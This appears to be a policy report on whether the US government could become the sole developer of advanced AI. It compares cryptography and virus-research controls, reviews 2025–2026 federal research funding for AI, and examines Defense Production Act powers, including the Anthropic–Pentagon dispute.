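The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Good public research on codes threatened its interception work because foreign governments could use the research to make their messages unreadable. Banisar's *Stopping Science* describes a campaign that began after the Second World War to limit public cryptography and preserve the government's ability to listen in. For about thirty years the campaign needed little force because hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies worked on the subject.

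That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap. The two publicly agree on a large prime number *p* and another number *g*. One secretly picks a number *a* and sends *g^a* mod *p*, the remainder when *g^a* is divided by *p*. The other secretly picks *b* and sends *g^b* mod *p*. Each raises the number they received to the power of their own secret number, and both get *g^(ab)* mod *p*, which becomes the key. An eavesdropper sees *p*, *g* and both messages, but nobody knew a practical way to compute *a* or *b* from these when *p* was large.

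Public-key cryptography can be described in a paragraph and run on any computer, so the NSA could control it only by keeping the idea secret. According to an internal NSA history, since declassified, the agency regarded the technique as classified even though it accepted that Diffie and Hellman had invented it without access to secret material. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had found the same principle a few years earlier, but keeping it secret did not prevent Diffie and Hellman from rediscovering it.

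The NSA had some influence over funding for cryptography research, but not enough to control the research. In 1975 a researcher with a National Science Foundation grant asked whether the NSA had sole legal authority to fund work on cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for this, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Two NSA representatives visited the foundation in May 1977 to discuss closer coordination, and the foundation agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for technical review but kept the funding decisions for itself. In 1980 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman learned that the foundation would not pay for part of his project because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman did not want the NSA's money, and after a public dispute the foundation offered to fund the work itself. A single agency that controlled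 all the grants might have been able to use them to control the research.

The first open threat came in July 1977, when J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published much of the new work, and warned that its publications and conferences might be breaking export law. He wrote as a private member and did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes his warning as an unofficial one about a conference presentation by the Stanford group. The talks went ahead that October, but Hellman presented his students' papers himself, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, while the students stood silently beside him.

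In 1978 the government used a stronger power, the *secrecy order*. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and the Patent Office issued an order that made it a crime for him to discuss his own invention. A group of inventors in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. An outcry in the press over both cases led the government to rescind Davida's order in June and the other in October. The U.S. Congress found in a report on invention secrecy that no court had ever reviewed whether such an order was appropriate.

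The NSA then tried persuasion. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, asked for a dialogue with universities, and the American Council on Education set up a study group. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented from the report. Some researchers submitted papers, but a voluntary scheme could only restrain people who already thought restraint was sensible. In 1982 the National Academies concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would inhibit science and weaken the country's technology enough to harm its security.

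By the 1990s the government was relying mainly on export controls. It classed strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad without a licence was arms trafficking. Companies could fairly easily export products with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke such a key in eight days using computers at his institute and elsewhere. American customers could buy products with 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values and were far beyond the reach of such an attack. American firms complained that they were losing business to foreign ones that could sell strong encryption anywhere. Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program PGP, released in 1991, had also spread around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His publisher printed the source code as a book, which anyone could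 lawfully send overseas, and volunteers there scanned it back into a computer.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it with a paper explaining it. The department replied that he would need a licence as an arms exporter. Bernstein sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that requiring government permission to publish it was a *prior restraint*, a form of censorship that American courts almost never allow. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and an appeals court upheld the result by two votes to one in May 1999.

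Bernstein got what he wanted in practice, but his case is a weaker precedent than people often suppose because it left no binding appellate ruling that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The appeals court withdrew its decision when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. Before they could rule, the government loosened its regulations in January 2000. Anyone could now publish encryption source code on the internet after notifying the authorities, and companies could export most ordinary products. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after the government said it would not enforce the rules against Bernstein's work.

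The controls probably failed less because of lawsuits than because of the technology and the demand for it. Encryption required no scarce ingredient, people outside the government had invented the important methods independently, and foreign firms could sell what American firms could not. By the late 1990s, banks and online shops also needed strong encryption to do business, so the NSA was opposing a large industry as well as a few professors. The controls did delay the spread of strong encryption, but they also left a security flaw that researchers found in 2015. Many web servers still accepted the weak keys designed for the old export rules, which let attackers break into connections that should have been secure.

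Marc Andreessen says officials threatened to classify the mathematics of AI. This history suggests that such a threat would be hard to carry out. The government had already tried to keep a branch of mathematics secret and failed, even though it had a capable agency and criminal penalties, and the field had only a few dozen active academics.

### Virus research

*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is uncontroversial. The dispute is about experiments that could make a virus more contagious or more deadly to people, because an accident could start a pandemic.

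The dispute began in late 2011, when a federal advisory board considered two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The strain had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between humans. The researchers had altered it so that it passed through the air between ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts how the board asked two journals to leave out the sensitive details, though it had no legal power over publication, and then changed its mind in March 2012. By then 39 influenza researchers had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

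The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at its own laboratories. Federal scientists had shipped live anthrax they believed was dead, contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, as Epstein points out, but they made people doubt that even the best laboratories could contain a more dangerous virus. They are also a reason to doubt the usual assumption in arguments for a state monopoly, that government custody is safer than private custody.

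In *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of biomedical research, told the scientists it funded that the government would release no new money for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The health department, HHS, said that work already under way on government contracts had to stop, while researchers with grants were asked to stop voluntarily. An agency head could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

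The funding pause affected few projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025) counts 18 projects and contracts, of which seven later received exemptions, leaving 11. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* puts the total at 21 studies. In two of the paused projects, the scientists kept their money because HHS redirected it to other work within the same awards.

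Fears about the research remained, but NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, once the health department had set up a system for reviewing risky proposals (NIH, 2017). Review turned out to be light. The department counted only four projects reviewed, and Reason (2025) reported that the panel let almost all of the experiments it saw proceed without changes.

Covid-19 revived the issue. NIH had funded research on bat coronaviruses that involved the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics argued that the 2014 pause should have covered this research, and NIH denied this. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that cut off federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended federally funded work of this kind elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The order also directed officials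 to create a public reporting system that would cover privately funded research as far as the law allowed.

Two days after the order, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) stopped new applications for such research. In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would terminate or suspend existing projects without considering requests for exceptions, and it gave everyone it funded until the end of the month to check their own work. By late July, it had suspended more than 40 awards, and its deputy director had flagged another 172 for possible suspension.

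At least 22 of the suspended awards funded tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy organisation that wants the money restored. Many of these projects used standard methods to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, and some aimed to weaken it. The group cites a Washington Post report that the deputy director added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after NIH's own reviewers had judged them safe. In its *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy* (2025), the American Society for Microbiology objected on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would leave the country more vulnerable to infectious disease. These are interested parties, but judging by the numbers, the 2025 order seems to have reached well beyond the pandemic viruses that had prompted the earlier pause. Officials applied a broad definition in a hurry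 and stopped a good deal of work that few specialists considered dangerous.

The order's deadlines passed in 2025 without a replacement policy, which appeared in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent easier to transmit or resistant to treatment, and the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might lead to such an outcome can be funded after an independent body reviews it. Scientists who break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

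Scientists disagreed about how far the policy would reach. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency had written its own requirements. In mid-November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still showed them as pending. By then, some laboratories had been waiting for well over a year.

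This policy is the closest precedent for the claim that a government will withdraw academic money from research it considers too dangerous, and it makes that claim plausible, but it is a poor precedent for the rest of the scenario. A laboratory that takes no federal money may legally carry on, because the policy only "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar oversight, with a warning that not doing so could count against it in any future application for federal funds. The U.S. government concedes in a footnote that stopping everyone would require a new statute. Universities that receive federal life-science money must also report their privately funded experiments of this kind, so the rules restrict institutions that depend on grants the most.

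The prohibition applies to scientists in federal laboratories as well as to professors, so the government did not keep the forbidden experiments for itself. Most officials who thought the experiments too dangerous for universities also thought them too dangerous for the government. Projects critical to national security can get a faster review, but the policy does not create a state programme to carry out the research it forbids.

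The policy also keeps purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, eligible for federal money unless it involves a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The White House will convene a group to monitor work where biology and AI meet. The government has gone further in defunding dangerous science in this field than in any other, but so far it has chosen to monitor the AI part.

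### What made control possible

| | Nuclear energy | Cryptography | Virus research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials feared | Other countries building the bomb | Codes the NSA could not break | A pandemic from a laboratory |
| What they controlled | Material, plants, information and patents | Exports, some patents, papers by consent | Federal research money |
| University funding | Grew enormously | Continued | Stopped for selected projects |
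| Did control hold? | At home, but not against rival states | No | Only for federally funded work |
| How it ended | Civilian use opened from 1954; weapons still a state monopoly | Export rules loosened in 2000 | First pause lifted in 2017; suspensions from 2025 partly continuing |

Nuclear control worked largely because only enormous plants could produce the material for a bomb, and inspectors could count the plants. Cryptography was harder to control because it required only a computer. AI resembles nuclear energy during training, which depends on scarce chips. Once the weights are released, it resembles cryptography because anyone can copy them.

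The government had also built the nuclear industry itself. The army already owned the plants, the scientists' contracts and the secrets, so in 1946 Congress had no shareholders to buy out or customers to cut off. It only had to prevent a private industry from starting. With frontier AI, the government would have to take the technology from companies that invented much of it and have more than a billion customers. The history of encryption suggests that those customers matter a great deal, since the NSA had no hope of restricting encryption once ordinary commerce depended on it.

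The number of outsiders also matters. Knowledge of how to train large models has already spread around the world, so a law like the Restricted Data provisions would come decades too late for most of the theory. But the leading companies now keep many of their best techniques secret, and only a few of them can afford a frontier training run. A government could supervise those few companies more easily than it could supervise the world's cryptographers. Chinese developers would still be outside its reach, much as Soviet physicists were beyond the reach of the Atomic Energy Commission.

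Suspending grants, the method used on virus research, would be the easiest to copy because an administration can do it without asking Congress. It worked on biologists because so many depend on NIH funding. Frontier AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so cutting off research grants would hardly slow them. The cuts would fall on university researchers, who do not build frontier models and include many of the people studying how to make them safe.

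## Are universities losing public money for AI research, and is fear of AI the reason?

American universities are losing public research money, some of it for AI, but fear of AI does not appear to be the reason. The administration is giving universities fewer grants, but it treats AI as a national priority and has been moving research money towards it.

Federal research money passes through three stages: the president sends Congress a request, Congress passes an appropriation, and an agency awards grants. The figures for each stage differ widely. The National Science Foundation is the most important agency here. It provides about a quarter of federal support for research at American universities, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing, lists it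 as the largest federal funder of university computer science. The government's fiscal year starts in October, so fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026.

### What the president asked for and what Congress gave

For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation, 57% less than the year before. Congress instead gave it $8.75 billion, about 3% less than in fiscal 2025, as part of a bipartisan deal described in FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The president signed the deal on 23 January 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026).

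In April 2026 the administration again asked for almost the same cut, to $4.0 billion for fiscal 2027. *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the foundation would make 2,100 research grants, compared with 5,800 in fiscal 2025, although the average grant would be 14% larger. Computer science would lose 63% of its money, less than engineering (75%), biology (72%) or the mathematical and physical sciences (67%). The foundation estimates that it would fund 7% of the proposals it received instead of 18%.

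Congress looks unlikely to agree to this either. In April, a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion, 20% below the fiscal 2026 level, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF*. In November, the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft bill with a modest increase, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* puts the Senate figure at $8.83 billion. Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the fiscal year began, and a stopgap measure runs out on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). In early December, the last full-year sum Congress had approved was still the $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026.

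Zhang reports that the administration's request would cut AI funding across the whole foundation by 32%, to $655 million. The administration had requested the same amount a year earlier, which the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) calculated was 3.1% above the fiscal 2024 level. The same request is now a cut because the baseline rose. Together, the two percentages imply that the foundation's AI spending went from about $636 million in fiscal 2024 to about $960 million in fiscal 2025, either because it funded more work on AI or because it started to count more projects as AI.

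| | 2024 plan | 2025 plan | 2026 request | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole foundation | $9.06 billion | $9.06 billion | $3.90 billion | $3.96 billion |
| AI, in all fields | $636 million | about $960 million | $655 million | $655 million |
| AI's share | 7% | about 11% | 17% | 17% |

The administration proposed spending about a third less on AI research than the foundation had planned for fiscal 2025. But because it proposed deeper cuts to nearly everything else, AI's share of the foundation's budget would more than double from 2024.

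### What universities actually received

Universities can lose money even when Congress refuses a cut, because the National Science Foundation (NSF) decides how quickly to award its grants. It made about 11,380 awards a year between fiscal 2021 and 2024. In fiscal 2025 it made about 8,650, the fewest since 1985, according to the university association AAU, which cites the tracking project Grant Witness. By mid-September 2026, with two weeks of the fiscal year left, it had made only 6,200, about 45% below the 2021–2024 average, although Congress had hardly changed its budget. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, reports that these awards totaled $6.3 billion, compared with $8.1 billion at the same point a year earlier.

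Some of the causes are administrative. The government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, and the White House was slow to release the National Science Foundation's budget. The foundation has also lost roughly a third of its staff since January 2025, according to *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) by Widder, a long-time advocate for the agency.

A change in accounting explains more of the fall. The foundation used to pay many grants in yearly instalments, but staff say it now mostly has to set aside the full amount at the start. For example, a three-year grant of $600,000 would take $200,000 from the first year's budget under the old method and all $600,000 under the new one. The same budget therefore pays for fewer new grants, even though each winner still receives the full sum. This part of the decline should ease once the foundation has paid off its older commitments.

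The foundation also held money back. It put $1 billion into a central account that its ordinary grant programmes could not use, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature*. An anonymous employee said that most of this was for "Grand Research Challenges", a programme in fields such as AI and advanced materials. By October the estimate had grown to $1.4 billion, about a fifth of the foundation's main research budget, according to a New York Times figure quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026).

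Two sources told the New York Times that the administration wanted the money for priorities including AI and quantum computing. A spokesman for the foundation said it had moved the funds to invest in its own priorities, in line with the administration's wider plans. The foundation does not have to return this money at the end of the fiscal year, so universities may still receive some of it. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman, has asked whether the delay violates Congress's power over spending. She is likely to lead the House Science Committee from January, and FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reports that she plans to investigate.

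The foundation has shifted its spending from academic disciplines towards technology. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compares fiscal 2024 with fiscal 2026, two years in which Congress gave the main research account the same total. The six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%, while the directorate for technology and partnerships grew 46% to $901 million. Congress had said that no directorate's funding should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six fell further, including the one for computer science. This shift hurts universities because they receive about 80% of the foundation's money overall, whereas 41% of the technology directorate's fiscal 2025 budget went by law to small businesses.

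The foundation is only one of the agencies involved. Nadworny (2026), in *After his university cutbacks, Trump announces $100 million for STEM researchers*, reports that the administration has cancelled or paused more than $11 billion in federal research money at universities over two years, across all subjects.

### Where the money is meant to go

The government's main AI project for science is the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy is building a platform that connects the country's supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data, with the aim of doubling the productivity of American research within a decade. By March 2026 the department had signed agreements with 24 companies, universities and philanthropies, published a list of 26 scientific challenges, and set up a consortium on AI models under Argonne National Laboratory. A 2025 budget law provided $150 million to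 prepare scientific data for AI and another $115 million for AI work at the agency responsible for nuclear weapons.

On 22 July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). On the same day Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told Congress that total federal funding for research would fall in 2027. That month his office also issued a report and a budget memorandum that favoured individual scientists and AI over universities.

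The foundation has also started to look outside universities. In May 2026 it announced X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme for independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs working on problems that suit neither academic nor industrial laboratories. Eos reported that the foundation had cut the budgets of hundreds of its programmes by up to 30%, and that unnamed sources suspected the cuts were meant to pay for X-Labs. University scientists can presumably join these teams, but their universities would no longer be the usual recipients of the money.

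Most of the new money is for using AI in science, and much less seems to be for studying AI itself. The Genesis Mission is meant to help researchers such as a chemist who wants a model to choose the next experiment. It suits a computer scientist studying why models mislead their users less well, and that work depends more on the ordinary grants that have become scarce. Government spending on AI can therefore rise while academic research on how AI works declines.

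The largest proposal is military. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon has asked for $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own. That is about 70 times the foundation's request for AI research. The Pentagon wanted Congress to provide the money through a separate budget package, a strategy that House appropriators have called risky. If Congress agreed, the government would be buying its own computers for AI while cutting university grants. The two decisions would have different reasons, and neither would stop a company or university from developing AI, although from outside they would look much like a state taking over AI and dropping the universities.

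### Whether fear explains the cuts

The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) attributes the proposed cut to the foundation's budget to "a constrained fiscal environment" and a need to concentrate on the most important problems. It places AI and quantum science in a special category for fields of "the highest strategic importance to the Nation". Its budget overview never gives the dangers of AI as a reason for spending less on it, and neither does the House Science Committee's briefing. By contrast, when the National Institutes of Health stopped funding dangerous virus experiments, it named the experiments and the danger.

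Officials may not disclose their motives, so the pattern of the cuts is better evidence than their explanations. A government that feared academic AI research would presumably cut it more than harmless subjects, but the administration proposed smaller percentage cuts for AI than for biology or engineering. The pattern is even clearer in the social sciences, where the foundation's directorate made only 84 new awards in roughly the first ten months of fiscal 2026, about 11% of its usual number. Those awards were mainly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, while sociology, economics and political science received none, so a connection with AI seems to have protected projects in that directorate.

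The administration is also trying to spread knowledge of AI. The foundation's plans include training for workers and small businesses, and supplements of up to $25,000 for groups that help schoolchildren build AI projects. This makes it seem less likely that the administration is quietly defunding professors for fear of what they might discover.

In the budget documents, the danger of AI appears only as a reason to spend more. The administration asked for an extra $16 million for the model testers at CAISI, which would bring the centre's budget to $27 million. Part of the increase would pay for evaluations of national security threats. Fear may be moving a little money to government experts, but $16 million is too small to explain the proposed $4.8 billion cut to the foundation.

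Politics explains some of the losses better than fear of AI does. In spring 2025 Zachary Terrell, who worked with the administration's cost-cutting team, DOGE, wrote that the White House had sent him a list of "misinformation related grants" to terminate. His message appears in FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*. A White House spokesperson linked the team's work at the foundation to the president's order against diversity programmes. Some of the terminated projects may have involved AI, but officials chose them for other reasons.

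The administration also froze or terminated research funding at several universities in 2025, alleging that they had broken anti-discrimination rules, for instance by failing to protect students from antisemitism. Harvard sued, and a federal judge ruled that terminating its funding was illegal. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) found that the foundation had also put new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale on hold in April 2026. The four won 218 new grants in 2024 but had received 13 so far in the 2026 fiscal year. Proposals that normally took about ten days to finalise had waited 91 days on average. The White House denied acting against the four universities, and the foundation lifted the formal hold on three of them in late May. Several of the stalled proposals were about quantum information, one of the administration's two favourite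 fields, which suggests that the subject of the research was not the reason for the hold.

The evidence therefore points to a mixture of causes for the cuts of 2025 and 2026, namely a general effort to reduce spending, hostility towards some universities and topics, and a deliberate shift of money towards the administration's priorities. The cuts are not an early sign of a policy of halting grants out of fear of AI. But if a university experiment with AI caused serious harm, officials could pause grants within days, as they did with virus research.

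Other governments have read the same warnings about AI, so their spending also helps test whether fear of AI leads to cuts in research funding. Britain announced £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, in November 2023, during the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. The same ministers expressed concern about AI and increased support for academic AI research in the same week. The machine opened in July 2025, and the government promised to expand its public computing for AI research twentyfold by 2030. China's central government raised its science and technology budget by 10% in 2025, to about 398 billion yuan. That figure covers all of science, so it is weak evidence about university AI funding, but it shows that a rival state is increasing its research budget.

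### Why universities left the frontier

Universities lost their lead over companies after 2014, well before the cuts. Widder's figures show that the budget of the foundation, universities' main public funder in computer science, stayed near its inflation-adjusted peak from 2010 to 2021, so companies pulled ahead while that budget was still high. The budget has since declined, and in fiscal 2026 it was worth about as much as in 2006, adjusted for inflation.

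The main cause was the cost of computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in a single quarter of 2026, which is more than Congress gave the National Science Foundation for all the sciences it supports in the whole of fiscal 2026. The $655 million that the administration requested for AI research would cover about six days of Anthropic's spending. Even if Congress tripled that amount and gave it all to one university, that university could not compete.

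The foundation is helping build one large shared machine, the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, which the University of Texas at Austin leads. The administration requested $81 million for its construction in fiscal 2027. A facility like this lets academics run experiments they couldn't run on their department's own computers, but it has to serve all the sciences. It can help universities stay in AI research, but it won't return them to the frontier.

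Companies also outbid universities for researchers. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme about $250 million over four years. That is roughly the same as the $247 million the administration requested for the foundation's entire graduate fellowship programme in fiscal 2027. Few researchers receive such offers, but ordinary salaries at AI companies are also far above what a university can pay. Scientists who want to work on the largest models have a second reason to leave, because the companies have the computers.

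Reversing the recent cuts would therefore not bring frontier development back to universities. The cuts harm the research universities can still afford.

### What universities still supply

Universities train most of the people AI companies hire. The fiscal 2027 request would cut funding for the foundation's graduate fellowships by 43%, and the foundation expects the number of people involved in its programmes, from senior researchers to schoolchildren, to fall by 69%. Graduate training is already shrinking for other reasons. Nadworny reports that fewer international students are enrolling in American graduate programmes, partly because of visa disruptions, and that many research institutions have shrunk or closed doctoral programmes. In October 2026 the administration proposed charging foreign students up to $100,000 for a popular work visa after graduation.

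The harm would be slow to appear, because a company that needs engineers next year can hire people who already have doctorates. AI systems also now do a growing share of the research that junior staff used to do, and companies may need fewer graduates as a result. But doctoral training takes five or six years, so a government that discovered a shortage in 2032 could not fix it quickly.

Universities also develop basic methods long before they have commercial value. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton did much of the early work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. AI companies now use it to train their best models. In its budget request, the foundation credits its long support of AI research with "setting the stage for today's AI revolution". Nobody can say which of the proposals it now rejects would have had similar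 results. In 2021, when the foundation was making almost twice as many awards as in fiscal 2026, its director told Congress that it could fund only half of the proposals that deserved support.

Academics are also more likely than companies to publish what they find, and they can criticise a developer without losing their jobs. Both would matter more if the state were the only developer. The state would also need trained people, as it did when the Atomic Energy Commission paid for university physicists. A government planning to take over AI development would have good reason to fund universities generously, and the current cuts would make its job harder.

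## Which legal powers could make the state the only authorised developer?

No American statute makes the government the only lawful developer of advanced AI or lets the president declare it so. Other laws give the president power over parts of the work. He can make chipmakers fill government orders first, require a licence before foreigners use a model, or keep an invention secret. Congress wrote these laws with steel mills, sanctions and weapons in mind, and lawyers disagree about how far they apply to AI.

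### The Defense Production Act

Three parts of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I covers compulsory orders and the allocation of resources, Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII includes the power to demand information. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, the latest extension ends with the stopgap funding law on 11 December 2026.

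The government's mildest power is to demand information from developers. President Biden's 2023 reporting order relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act. It applied to training runs above 10^26 operations and did not require developers to run any particular test. President Trump revoked the order, but this did not affect the statute, so another president could restore the reporting rule without Congress.

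Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government pay companies rather than command them. The Trump administration has mostly used the act this way, most recently to put $150 million into gasoline and diesel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported. Title III could also help finance a state AI project, but Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single industrial shortage require an act of Congress. $50 million would buy very little of the computing a frontier AI project needs.

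Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the power to compel, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates into two parts. The first lets the government place priority orders, which a company must fill before its other orders. Defence officials regularly place such orders, including for software. An order for AI would give the government the same product as other customers, but sooner.

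The second part lets the president make a company accept a contract it is able to fulfil, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, has found that the government has barely used it since. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, published by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, treats the act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI, but recommends that Congress update it.

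Title I of the Defense Production Act exempts "contracts of employment" from the government's power to issue priority orders. The government could therefore order a company to deliver computing time, but could not use priority orders to make researchers work for a state project.

### Whether allocating chips could amount to a ban

The most plausible theory of a monopoly without new legislation relies on the allocation power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests in a footnote that the government could monopolise the computers needed for frontier training, creating a "de-facto ban" on training runs outside its own project. OpenAI and its competitors would stay in private hands and could keep selling their existing models, but could not train new frontier models.

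Priority orders alone would rarely make the state the only developer. Suppose, for illustration, that American data centres can support ten frontier training runs at once. A state project that needed enough capacity for three would delay some rivals but leave room for seven other runs. To stop every rival, the government would have to order nearly all of the country's capacity and have a use for it.

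An allocation order could more directly make the state the only authorised developer. The Commerce Department's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* regulations allow several types of order, including directives to stop using a resource for a particular purpose. A related regulation reproduced by Lexaris defines an "allotment" as the maximum quantity of something for a specific use. In principle, officials could set the allotment of advanced chips for private frontier training at zero.

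There is good reason to doubt that controlling the distribution of chips to stop private AI development would survive in court. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. A real shortage of chips might satisfy this test, but a wish to stop others from training models probably would not, because the test concerns the government's own needs. If the state project had enough chips, the legal case for taking the rest would largely disappear.

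Judges would probably also apply the *major questions doctrine*, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress when it claims a power of great economic importance. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down most of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein argues that a demand under the act becomes harder to defend the further it goes beyond priority access to existing products. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a literal reading seems to allow the ban, but says its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

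A government can also use the act to become a developer without excluding other developers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) proposed that the president use it to obtain chips for a public cloud service if Congress would not pay for one. The aim was to increase competition in a concentrated industry.

Congress may narrow Title I through the DPA Modernization Act, which would limit the title's priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, and *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) would add it to the annual defence bill. The change would restrain presidents less than it seems to, because they can declare national emergencies themselves and often do.

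### Whether the act could change a model

In February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its model Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says the legality of the demand depends on whether the government wanted different contract terms or a different model.

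If the government wanted Claude without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, it could argue that this is the same product, with the same weights and abilities. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. The regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation language somewhat favours the government in this argument.

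Forced retraining would be harder to justify. A model retrained to drop its refusals looks like a new product, and Baker argues that if Congress had meant to make companies produce things they do not ordinarily supply, it would have said so clearly. The government could point to the act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. Some federal agencies have also taken the view that the government can make companies accept such orders. But when the FBI used a different, weaker statute in 2015 and 2016 to try to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one judge refused because Congress had chosen not to grant that authority.

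There is also a practical difficulty. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on experience of technical work at a frontier laboratory to imagine such a dispute. The company argues that nobody fully understands how a model's intelligence depends on the training that shapes its refusals. It says the government can supply a design when it orders a tank, but not when it orders an equally intelligent model without those refusals.

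The government therefore had a reasonable claim to new terms, but its claim to a new model was weak. No court ruled on either claim because, as Lawfare reported, the administration apparently dropped the threat and used another measure. Even if the government had won on both, the military would have received a version of Claude, but Anthropic and its competitors would still have been free to develop new models.

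### Export controls

Export law covers know-how as well as goods. Under the *deemed export* rule, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. A company might therefore need a licence before showing controlled files to a foreign engineer on its own staff. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt.

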